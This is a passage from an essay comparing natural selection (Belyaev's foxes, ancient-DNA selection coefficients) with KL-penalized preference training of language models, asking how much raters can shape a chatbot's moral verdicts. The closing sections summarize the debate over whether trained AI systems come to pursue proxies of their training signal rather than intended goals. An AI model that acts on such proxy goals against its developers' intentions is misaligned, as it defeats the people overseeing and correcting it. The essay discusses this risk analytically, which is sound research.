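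Selection was severe, and in later years typically no more than 4 or 5 percent of male foxes and about 20 percent of females bred. The team didn't train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that tameness would reflect their genes and not their experience. To separate the two, the team also gave newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between females that reacted differently to people. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively the foxes responded to an experimenter.

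By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the team added a class for them, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. They made up 2 percent of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that the share rose to 18 percent by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations.

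The "elite" share rose from 2 percent to 75 percent in fewer than 30 generations, a log-odds shift of about 5. A variant with a 1 percent advantage would need about 500 generations for the same shift, or some 12,500 years in humans. The comparison is rough, because "elite" is a grade of behaviour and not a gene, but the difference in speed is so large that it would remain even if these estimates were well off.

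Selection also changed the foxes' development. Selected pups first show fear at nine weeks or later, compared with about six weeks for unselected pups, so they have longer to bond with people. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, adds that by the fifteenth generation the selected foxes' stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes.

Belyaev had also predicted that selecting for tameness would change other traits, and the team reported floppy ears, curled tails and patches of white fur. If selection on one disposition had produced all of these, its influence would have been very broad. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the founders' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph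 shows a fur promoter holding one of these foxes in his arms. White patches and several of the other supposed by-products had appeared on the Canadian farms long before Belyaev's experiment. Because the breeding populations were so small, drift could also explain even large genetic differences between the selected foxes and the others.

*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of these points about the foxes' origins but argues that the critics defined domestication traits too strictly. The dispute is mainly about ears, tails and coats, and Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit differences in social development, so the main result for tameness still holds.

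The foxes' history on farms changes what that result means. Dugatkin writes that the experiment started from what amounted to wild foxes, but Trut writes that the founders were already tamer than their wild relatives. Lord and colleagues argue that Belyaev was selecting among variants the population already contained, which would explain why behaviour changed within ten generations. He had much less success with wild river otters, few of which bred in captivity, and he gave up the attempt. The foxes' friendliness took little selection partly because the founders already had much of what it required.

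Even very strong selection on one disposition may leave the rest of an animal's behaviour largely unchanged. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 scientific opinion on fur farming, describes an experiment in which researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for less fear of people. The birds became calmer and more tolerant of one another, but they were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust. According to the opinion, domestication usually changes how readily an animal does something and seldom alters the basic behaviours of its species.

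### Selection in ancient DNA

Nobody selected humans as strictly as Belyaev selected foxes, but geneticists can now estimate how strong selection on our recent ancestors was. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry et al., 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration makes such data hard to interpret, because a variant can become common when its carriers move in. The researchers therefore tested whether knowing when people lived helped to predict how common a variant was, after accounting for their ancestry.

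Researchers found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99 percent. Outside a group of immune genes that evolves unusually fast, the selection coefficients ranged from 0.43 to 4.3 percent, with a median of 0.86 percent. At the median strength, constant selection would raise a variant's frequency from 1 percent to about 24 percent in 10,000 years.

Selection in one direction often did not last. One variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, with a selection coefficient of 2.3 percent. Selection then turned against it, and its frequency fell to about 3 percent. Akbari and colleagues argue that such changes must have been common. If selection this strong had acted steadily on this many variants for tens of thousands of years, human populations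 would differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do so at only a handful. The researchers attribute only about 2 percent of the change in variant frequencies to selection in a consistent direction.

The study contains very little about morality. Strongly selected variants were nearly six times as important for blood, immune and inflammatory traits as comparable variants from the rest of the genome. For behavioural traits the ratio was 1.23, which could be due to chance, and for mental and psychiatric traits it was 0.99. Akbari and colleagues think brain-related traits depend on so many genes that selection on any one is usually too weak to detect.

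When Akbari and colleagues added up the small effects of many variants, they found that the combination that today predicts higher scores on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 of a standard deviation over 10,000 years, and the combination that predicts schizophrenia fell by the same amount. But they warn against reading these trends as selection for test scores or against schizophrenia as we know it. They estimated the variants' effects using data from modern industrial societies, but for most of the period in which selection acted, societies were preliterate and nobody could have measured test scores or years of schooling. Many of the variants linked to schooling also affect body fat and the risk of diabetes, so selection may have been acting on something else. The researchers do not try to reconstruct generosity or guilt, which would be harder still to infer from bones.

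Ancient DNA is also too recent to settle the matter. The tendencies that interest Street, such as caring for offspring and returning favours, existed long before farming. In *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, Whalen reports that David Reich, one of the study's senior authors, considers the period from 1 to 2 million years ago the most important in human evolution and says that ancient DNA cannot be used to study it.

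### What is known about moral tendencies

Selection can act on a moral tendency only if people differ in it partly for genetic reasons. Twin studies generally attribute part of the variation in traits close to morality, such as empathy and agreeableness, to genes. This suggests that selection could act on such traits now, and it probably could in the past.

Heritability, however, measures how much genetic differences explain the differences between people, not the features they share. Almost everyone has two eyes, and the few exceptions are often due to injury, so the heritability of eye number is close to zero even though selection shaped our eyes. If selection had given nearly everyone the same pull towards feeding their children, the heritability of that pull in a twin study might also be low. High heritability would not prove past selection either, since drift and mutation also produce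 heritable differences.

There is much less evidence about past selection on universal human traits. Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*, a critique of popular evolutionary psychology, explains why. Biologists often work out what a trait evolved for by comparing related species that have it with others that lack it. Our closest living relatives are chimpanzees and bonobos, but our lineage separated from theirs about six million years ago, and the species that would make the best comparison are extinct. Fossils preserve almost nothing about how early humans treated one another. Some of the feelings involved seem to be very old, however. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traced a system for care back to early primates, and systems for fear and rage back to before the first mammals. This supports Street's view that evaluative tendencies came before reflection, but it doesn't show how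 strongly selection acted on them, or how much they contribute to the judgement that it is wrong to lie to a sister.

No one has a credible selection coefficient for a human moral disposition, so the great age of our lineage is weak evidence that evolution shaped such dispositions deeply. Selection that was too weak to overcome drift, or that kept changing direction, could have left little trace even over millions of years. Strong selection can work much faster, as when Belyaev's team bred affectionate foxes from wary ones in about forty years. But it can work this quickly only if the population already contains the necessary variation, as Belyaev's Canadian foxes did. Otherwise, even the strictest breeder has to wait for new mutations.

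## How much change a KL penalty allows

Belyaev could change his foxes only as fast as their existing variation allowed. In preference training, the KL penalty also limits how far raters can shift a model's moral verdict, and the limit depends on β.

### The objective and its optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the aim of this training as a single quantity to maximize:

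$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here *y* is a response to some fixed prompt, and *r*(*y*) is its score from the reward model. The response has probability π_ref(*y*) under the reference model and π(*y*) under the model in training. The first term of *J* is the average score. The second contains the same KL divergence that Hledík and colleagues used for genomes, but with natural logarithms, so it is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat.

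At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot raise *J*, so an extra sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating *J* with respect to π(*y*) gives that worth, which must equal some constant *c* for every response:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = c$$

Solving for π(*y*) gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

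Training that reaches its optimum multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the constant *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one. *Z* cancels in the ratio between two responses A and B, so their log-odds shift by exactly (*r*_A − *r*_B)/β.

If β is zero, there is no KL penalty, and the best policy is to always give the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue it would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

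Researchers use two opposite conventions for β. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by β and sets the penalty at 1/β per nat, so a larger β allows more change. The formulas above follow the more common convention, in which a larger β allows less.

### A verdict that starts at 1 percent

Suppose the chatbot can give one of two verdicts on the woman who lied to her sister about being broke: the lie was wrong, or it was fine. Suppose also that the reference model gives the first verdict only 1 percent of the time, and that the reward model scores that verdict one point higher than the other. As in the Bradley–Terry example, a one-point lead means raters choose that verdict 73 percent of the time.

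| β | Final probability of "wrong" | Log-odds shift | KL cost in nats | Equivalent generations at *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 2 | 0.08 | 201 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 5 | 2.1 | 502 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 10 | 4.6 | 1,005 |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 25 | 4.6 | 2,512 |

With β at 1, the 1-to-99 odds that the chatbot condemns the lie grow by a factor of about 2.7, so it still hardly ever does. With β at 0.1, they grow by a factor of about 22,000 and the usual verdict reverses. That reversal requires a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is less than half a point, while the extra reward is almost a full point. With β at 1, the penalty for the same reversal would be 4.6 points, which a one-point reward advantage could not offset.

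The KL divergence levels off near the bottom of the table because, unlike the log-odds shift, it has an upper limit. For a verdict that starts at 1 percent, the limit is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, even if the verdict becomes certain.

A small β also exaggerates majorities. If the reference model had been evenly split and β were 1, the chatbot would condemn the lie 73 percent of the time, exactly matching the raters' split. With a β of 0.1, it would condemn the lie more than 99.99 percent of the time and almost never express the view of the other 27 percent of raters.

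Suppose, in a version of Street's counterfactual, that the raters had leaned the other way, so that condemning the lie scored a point lower. With β at 1, the chance of condemnation would fall to 0.4 percent instead of rising to 2.7 percent, so the chatbot would nearly always excuse the lie whichever way the raters leaned. With the looser penalty, β at 0.1, the verdict would depend almost wholly on the raters, because the chance of condemnation would be 99.6 percent if they favored condemning the lie and less than one in a million if they favored excusing it.

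All of this assumes a particular scale for the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 can keep the model close to its starting point in one training setup and let it change a lot in another.

### Selection, Bayes' rule and training

Natural selection also multiplies odds, and a constant selection coefficient *s* shifts a variant's log-odds by *t* ln(1 + *s*) over *t* generations. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes log-odds as the natural coordinates for this process. Setting this shift equal to the one from training gives the last column of the table. With a 1 percent advantage, selection needs about 1,005 generations, or about 25,000 years in humans, to match the shift training can produce at a β of 0.1. The shift of about 5 in Belyaev's foxes equals what training can produce at a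 β of 0.2.

In a single generation, selection multiplies each variant's share of the population by its fitness, then rescales the shares to sum to one. This is the optimum above with β equal to 1, the logarithm of fitness as the reward, and the previous generation as the reference. But evolution gets a new reference every generation, while developers usually keep the same one throughout training. Steady selection therefore keeps adding to the log-odds for as long as it lasts. With a fixed reference, the reward and β determine how far a model can move, and more training of the same kind won't take it past that limit.

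Researchers have drawn parts of this connection using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as the result of the update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that, in this interpretation, a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the evidence as almost certainly true.

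Bayes' rule has the same algebraic form as the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which types multiply in proportion to their fitness. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, credits Harper and Shalizi with noticing this independently in 2009. Shalizi's paper, *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), describes Bayesian updating as natural selection without new variation.

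The word "Bayesian" could mislead someone weighing a debunking argument, because updating on evidence sounds like getting closer to the truth. In Korbak and colleagues' account, the evidence is the assumption that the model is optimal by the reward model's standard. The algebra doesn't connect that standard to moral truth, so raters with terrible values would produce an equally valid update. Iacovacci makes a similar point about the replicator equation. Many processes involve proportional growth and rescaling, and most of them are not inferences.

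### Where the comparison is idealized

The figure of 1,005 generations assumes constant fitness, constant rewards, no mutation, no drift, and training that reaches its optimum. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on human variants often changed direction, and rewards can change too. Reflection AI collected fresh human ratings every two weeks while training Beam, a large language model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). When the model was weak, raters cared most about how much a response covered, but as it improved, they cared more about whether the response kept to the point.

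Mutation and drift have loose counterparts in training. A model learns from a finite sample of responses, so chance affects which ones training reinforces. And since the same parameters produce every answer, some answers change without anybody selecting them.

For a rare verdict, the assumption about reaching the optimum matters most. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that a model actually writes, so a verdict that turns up once in a hundred answers gets little reinforcement at first. Reflection AI borrowed from population genetics to predict how behaviours spread during training. In its equation, a behaviour's log-odds *L* change at the rate

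$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, *g* is its reward advantage in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. Under constant natural selection, log-odds grow equally fast at every frequency. Under this equation, they grow about 25 times more slowly at 1 percent than at 50 percent. A behaviour that climbs from 1 percent to 50 spends nearly nine-tenths of the time just getting to 10.

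The approach seems to work reasonably well. The company fitted the constant to a single run, then used a companion equation to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method based only on the best reward the starting model could reach in several attempts. The behaviour equation also correctly predicted whether certain bad habits, including needless formatting, would spread or shrink under different rewards. Needless formatting has little to do with moral judgement, but the equation doesn't depend on what the behaviour is.

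*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows why real training departs from the replicator equation, the textbook model of selection. Natural gradient ascent, an idealized method, would follow the equation exactly, while ordinary gradient training follows a "warped" version of it. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) also treats the equation as a convenient simplification.

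A developer who stops training after a fixed number of steps may therefore leave a rare verdict far short of the table's figures. β also doesn't reliably predict how far training will move a model. Bhatia and colleagues found that a larger β reduced changes in a model's stances under PPO, a widely used RLHF algorithm, but increased them under DPO.

### How much a few nats can change

Best-of-*n* sampling gives a feel for the size of a nat. A model writes *n* responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the winner, much as a breeder might keep one animal out of a litter. The model itself doesn't change, but the responses that users see follow a different distribution from the ones it writes. Researchers commonly give the KL divergence between the two as

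$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 3.6 nats for *n* = 100.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives an upper limit, not the exact value as many papers had claimed. The formula is nearly exact when every possible response is very improbable, as with long texts and moderate *n*, but it can be far too high when there are only a few outcomes. With two equally likely outcomes, the true figure never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. In the example where the model initially condemns the lie 1 percent of the time, picking the best of 100 answers would raise that to 63 percent, and the change in the verdict alone would amount to 2.3 nats.

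### What an average KL can hide

A KL of 4.6 nats on one prompt can reverse a verdict but may barely change the average over many prompts. If one prompt in a thousand raises a question like the woman's, and the answers to all of them go from 1 percent condemnation to 99.6, the average rises by less than 0.005 nats. The optimum is separate for each prompt, so the penalty doesn't restrain changes on rare questions any more than on common ones. Developers don't measure the KL on questions that never come up in training, although the answers to those may still change.

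A minority moral view could also disappear with very little increase in the penalty, because the penalty averages over the responses that the trained model gives and hardly reflects those it has stopped giving. Suppose the reference model tells one person in twenty that a lie like the woman's can be a kindness, and training removes this answer while leaving the proportions of the others unchanged. The KL in the penalty is only 0.05 nats. The KL in the other direction, which averages over the reference model's responses, would be infinite. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that raising β sharply reduced the KL in the penalty but reduced the KL in the other direction much more slowly.

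A high KL doesn't necessarily mean that a model's morals have changed either. The KL of a whole response is the sum of one part for the verdict and another for how the response expresses it, and the second part can grow with the length of the reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in typical implementations the penalty accumulates token by token, whereas the reward comes once, at the end. If changes in tone and layout add an average of 0.02 nats per token, they add 6 nats over a 300-token reply, which is more than it takes to reverse the verdict.

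Much of the pressure in preference training seems to concern style. Reflection AI's reward model scored long answers so highly that the company had to subtract points for length. Bhatia and colleagues report that most response pairs in two standard preference datasets differ more in things like tone and verbosity than in the values they express.

### What the penalty does prevent

The penalty is most effective against answers that the reference model almost never gives. For a kind of answer to rise from probability *p* to one half, its reward advantage must reach

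$$\beta \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This takes 13.8 points from a starting probability of one in a million when β is 1, and 1.4 points when β is 0.1. From one in a trillion, it takes 27.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that no reward is large enough if the starting probability is exactly zero. Language models normally give every string of words some tiny probability, so in practice the required reward is large but finite.

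Suppose the reference model would almost never tell the woman to ruin her sister. A slight preference for that answer among raters won't make it common unless β is very small, but a huge error in the reward model might. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not solve this problem when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few responses get wildly inflated scores. The optimum depends on the exponential of the reward, so one extremely high score can make up for a tiny starting probability.

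Developers can also get round the barrier by changing the reference model. Reflection AI wanted Beam to admit when it didn't know an answer, but at first the model rarely did so, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. The company therefore added examples to supervised fine-tuning, about two-thirds of which showed a model declining to answer, and then rewarded the behaviour. Belyaev depended on variation that his foxes already had, whereas developers can add a missing behaviour themselves. A large β therefore suggests that the raters' preferences changed the model little, but the fine-tuning examples may still have changed it a great deal.

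### How developers use the penalty now

Published values of β are often small. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses 0.1. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 for training on school mathematics problems. If rewards differed by one point and training reached its optimum, a β of 0.001 would shift the log-odds by 1,000, which is hardly a restraint. Some developers instead adjust β during training to keep the KL near a target.

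The resulting KL values are harder to compare. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-*n* sampling gives very good results with *n* below 1,000, which keeps the KL under 6 nats per response. Korbak and colleagues cite an RLHF experiment in which the average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. They say their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain this pattern. Reflection AI reports a median of 0.00022 nats per token, but that is the divergence between the copy of Beam that writes the responses and the slightly newer copy in training, so it doesn't measure how far the model has moved from its starting point.

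According to Lambert, a KL penalty against a reference model is still the most popular way to restrain a model in RLHF. Some developers who train models on checkable tasks have weakened or dropped it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several recent papers that argue for removing the penalty because models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics, drops it because the reference model would not fit in the memory of the team's two processors. But removing a penalty can hurt performance. In *Target Policy Optimization*, a common algorithm made more and more errors without a KL term when rewards came only at the end of a task, though that term measured divergence from a recent snapshot of the model, not from a fixed reference.

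*Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. If the rewards stayed the same and training reached its optimum before each replacement, the shifts would add up, so ten rounds at a β of 1 would change the verdict as much as one round at 0.1. The penalty would then limit how quickly the model changes but not how much it changes in total, which makes training more like evolution.

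Developers who don't use a KL penalty restrain their models in other ways. *Aryabhata 2* uses a method that limits how much the model gains from changing a response's probability in any one update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. When developers rely on early stopping, much of the restraint comes from keeping preference training short.

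## How long post-training lasts, and what it acts on

Preference training is short by any measure, but how short depends on whether one counts days, training steps, examples, computing power or bits of feedback. The resulting figures differ by a factor of a million or more.

### Days, steps and tokens

The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, published unusually full figures for the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3*. The last column here is the number of processors multiplied by the number of days.

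| Stage | Data | Time | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 44.5 days | 40,700 |
| Midtraining and long-document training | 100 billion tokens each | 2.5 days | 2,600 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples, used twice | 36 hours | 380 per run |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | up to 200,000 pairs, used once | at most 18 hours | at most 48 per run |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | about 100,000 prompts, 750 steps | 5 days | not given |
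| Reinforcement learning, extension | continued to 2,300 steps | 21 days | 4,700 |

Midtraining is further training of the base model on selected text. Before it was extended, post-training took about 9 days in total, compared with 47 for everything before it. But much of that time was spent trying out settings, testing the results and recovering from hardware problems. A single preference-tuning run used about 0.1% of the computing used to train the base model.

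Calendar time is the least informative unit for measuring training, because it depends on how many processors are used. The institute pretrained on 512 processors for 9.5 days and then on 1,024 for 35 more. With 1,024 from the start, it would have finished nearly five days sooner and produced much the same model. Geneticists count generations instead of years for a similar reason, and the nearest thing to a generation in training is a step, one adjustment of the parameters after one batch of data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reruns the later stages of a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, starting from a copy already pretrained for 1,907,359 steps. Midtraining adds 23,852 steps. A single pass through the 371,767 preference pairs, in batches of 128, takes about 2,900 steps, or one for every 660 steps of pretraining.

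Steps vary in size, though. The learning rate, a setting that determines how far each step moves the parameters, fell to about a tenth of its peak during the 32-billion-parameter model's pretraining. Counting tokens avoids this problem. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives totals for two small open models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 6.1 trillion tokens before post-training and 45 billion during it, or 0.7 percent as many. SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion before and 37.5 billion during, or 0.3 percent as many.

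Tokens don't provide the same amount of feedback in every stage. A model learns from every token in pretraining, whereas in preference training two responses of several hundred tokens each may provide only a single judgment about which one somebody preferred.

### How much raters can tell a model

A rater's choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information. A hundred thousand comparisons therefore carry at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. English text compresses to roughly one bit per character, so that is about as much information as 17,000 words of prose. If each of the 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens supplied one bit, the total would be nearly 700 gigabytes, about 55 million times the maximum for the comparisons.

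One bit per comparison is also too high an estimate. Suppose again that a one-point lead gives the better-scoring kind of answer a 73 percent chance of winning. Someone who began with no idea which kind raters preferred would learn about 0.16 bits from one choice, because more than a quarter of choices go the other way. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would supply about 2 kilobytes. Many comparisons also repeat what earlier ones established, such as that raters like polite replies.

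A reward model may score millions of new responses, but this adds no information about the raters beyond what their choices revealed. Anything else that influences its scores comes from the language model it is built on and the responses it trained on.

For the debunker, the bit count limits how many separate things the raters could have decided, but not how much each one matters. The same is true of the bits in a genome. If a model can already write both verdicts on the woman who lied to her sister about being broke, one bit is enough to specify which to give. But the model could not have learned what a sister, a loan or a lie is from twelve kilobytes of choices. The small count is therefore good evidence that the raters were choosing among dispositions that earlier training had made available, but it gives little reason to think their choice was unimportant.

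The limit applies only to the choice, and a model can still learn a great deal from the responses themselves. Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, was trained on 200,000 preference pairs that contain no raters' choices. For each prompt, a strong model from the Qwen family wrote the preferred response and a much weaker one from the same family wrote the rejected response. Once this rule is known, the labels add no information, so everything Olmo learns at this stage comes from the difference between the two models' writing. The developers chose this contrast to improve reasoning, and safety datasets supplied fewer than 12,000 of the prompts.

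Supervised fine-tuning also drew on other models. DeepSeek R1 generated the responses to about 86,000 safety prompts, and DeepSeek had used preference reward models in the last stage of R1's training. Preferences collected to train one model can therefore influence another model that learns to imitate its responses, and counting the second model's preference comparisons would not reveal that influence.

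### Whether post-training is still brief

Olmo 3's extra 21 days of reinforcement learning used about 11 percent as much computing as the whole base model, and roughly a hundred times as much as one preference-tuning run. Performance was still improving when the developers stopped for lack of computing power. Olmo 3 is far smaller than the leading commercial models, so its proportions may not carry over to them, but research on how to divide computing between training stages also suggests that reinforcement learning should often get more than a minimal share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes that this share should increase as total computing grows, based on curves fitted to training runs that include models of only 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a more mixed result in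 a simplified mathematical model, where pretraining gets the largest share and the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as total computing grows.

Post-training in general is no longer brief, though training for approval may still be. In the OLMo 2 1B rerun, all the reinforcement learning uses mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covers mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, with another language model judging the chat. A debunker who wants to cite the growth of reinforcement learning therefore needs to know how much of it rewards approval, which the total amount of computing doesn't show.

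The total compute also doesn't measure how much the model learned. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides the compute used in reinforcement learning into writing responses, scoring them and updating the model. Two runs with the same total can split it very differently. A developer who generates dozens of answers to each problem may use a lot of compute but update the model only a few times.

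The boundaries between stages have also blurred. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so the model trains on examples of assistant-like behaviour before post-training begins. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on AI alignment, mentions "alignment pre-training" and stresses the value of optimistic stories about AI in the pretraining text. In the other direction, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests adding midtraining data to reinforcement-learning updates, and reports that such unified training generalized best at almost every budget. If developers adopt such methods, a late, separate stage of approval may become harder to identify.

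Written principles complicate the count further. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the AI company Anthropic announced a document it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas its predecessor listed standalone principles. At one bit per character, a 500-word page of such explanation holds as much information as the theoretical maximum for 3,000 comparisons. The constitution also changes whom a debunker should investigate, because its writers gave reasons, which a critic can evaluate, whereas raters' choices come without any.

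More information doesn't guarantee a deeper disposition, though. The selective-breeding essay points out that a model could memorize such a document word for word and still play a badly behaved character. How the model uses the text depends on the rest of its training.

### Building a learner and changing an answer

Natural selection influences moral judgements only indirectly, as Street holds. Genes help to build a brain that learns in certain ways and finds certain things rewarding, and the person then acquires values by growing up in particular surroundings. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, bases much of his case against the evolutionary comparison on this indirectness. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), he argues that, given a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, evolution has no further influence on that person's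 values.

Training changes a language model's parameters directly, with no such intermediate step. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's answers, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. When raters prefer an answer that condemns the woman's lie, training adjusts the parameters that produced it.

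Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who use evolution as a warning about AI, accept this difference. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe the genome as a bottleneck. Its 3 billion DNA letters hold about 750 megabytes, and they say selection among our ancestors could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts billions or trillions of parameters after every batch. The contrast is sharpest for pretraining. In preference training, a batch of 128 comparisons carries at most 128 bits of raters' choices, so a model receives information about human approval at a rate closer to natural selection's than to pretraining's, although each bit acts on the answers themselves.

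A direct influence needs less time to have a given effect, so raters can do more than the small number of preference-training steps suggests. But evolution's indirect influence isn't necessarily harmless. If a pill made you trust one unreliable atlas, and you then read in it that baobabs are native to Australia, learning about the pill would undermine your belief even though the pill never acted on that belief directly. In the same way, if selection built a reward system that makes some judgements about relatives feel right, learning this could undermine those judgements. Pope's point does show that evolution left more room for something else, such as a good argument or a different upbringing, to intervene.

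Directness might also make a disposition narrower. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a small genome had to rely on simple solutions, and that making people really care about their friends was a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it could teach a chatbot to condemn lies told to sisters without teaching it to object to lying in general. The selective-breeding essay is more hopeful, because language models already represent complex ideas such as human welfare, and training can link those ideas to behaviour. No breeder could write such ideas into a dog's genome. Both accounts are plausible, and only tests on questions that the raters never saw could decide between them.

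### Who comes first

Natural selection gave our ancestors certain leanings, and culture and individual learning then built on them. A chatbot does its extensive learning first, so by the time people compare its answers, it has been trained on far more moral argument than a person could read in a lifetime. Preference training can make a verdict more or less common, but the possible verdicts and most of the concepts in them come from human writing.

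In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) calculates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Death erases these updates, except for what the person has passed on through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Each human starts again from a small inherited base, whereas preference training starts from nearly everything the model has learned. In this respect, raters are more like the supervisor of an educated new employee than like natural selection.

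In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman draws the comparison differently, matching all of gradient descent to evolution and human learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it. On this view, a chatbot's lifetime is the conversation. Raters adjusted its leanings before the conversation started, much as selection adjusted our ancestors' leanings before they began to reflect. If the woman objects to the verdict, the chatbot will reconsider it using dispositions that raters helped to shape.

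This partly revives Street's worry that the tools we use to examine our moral judgments are contaminated too. The worry is more serious if preference training changed not just the chatbot's verdict on lying but also the ideas about fairness, harm and trust it would use to reconsider that verdict.

Preference training comes last, so a slight influence from it may be more visible in a chatbot's answers than a larger, earlier one that later training has partly overwritten. People start using a chatbot soon after raters have finished with it, whereas culture has had many thousands of years to obscure or redirect the moral dispositions that natural selection began to shape.

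### The dispute over evolution as a model for training

Most people who argue about this comparison are asking whether AI systems will end up with the goals their developers intend. Selection favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares draws the general lesson that trained minds come to care about things that merely accompanied the training signal. Humans evolved a preference for tasty food rather than for whatever food would best spread their genes, and that preference has oddities, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. By the same reasoning, a chatbot whose raters mostly rewarded honest answers might come to favour the soothing tone that usually went with them.

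Pope replies that evolution could not have made humans value genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. They therefore couldn't differ in how much they valued it, and selection needs variation to act on. Language models do have concepts of honesty and harm. He also points out that human evolution happened only once, while billions of people have grown up, so we have far more evidence about how individual learning produces values. He originally gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight in his thinking about AI and evolution about 4 percent, though he later gave considerably more weight to results from machine learning itself.

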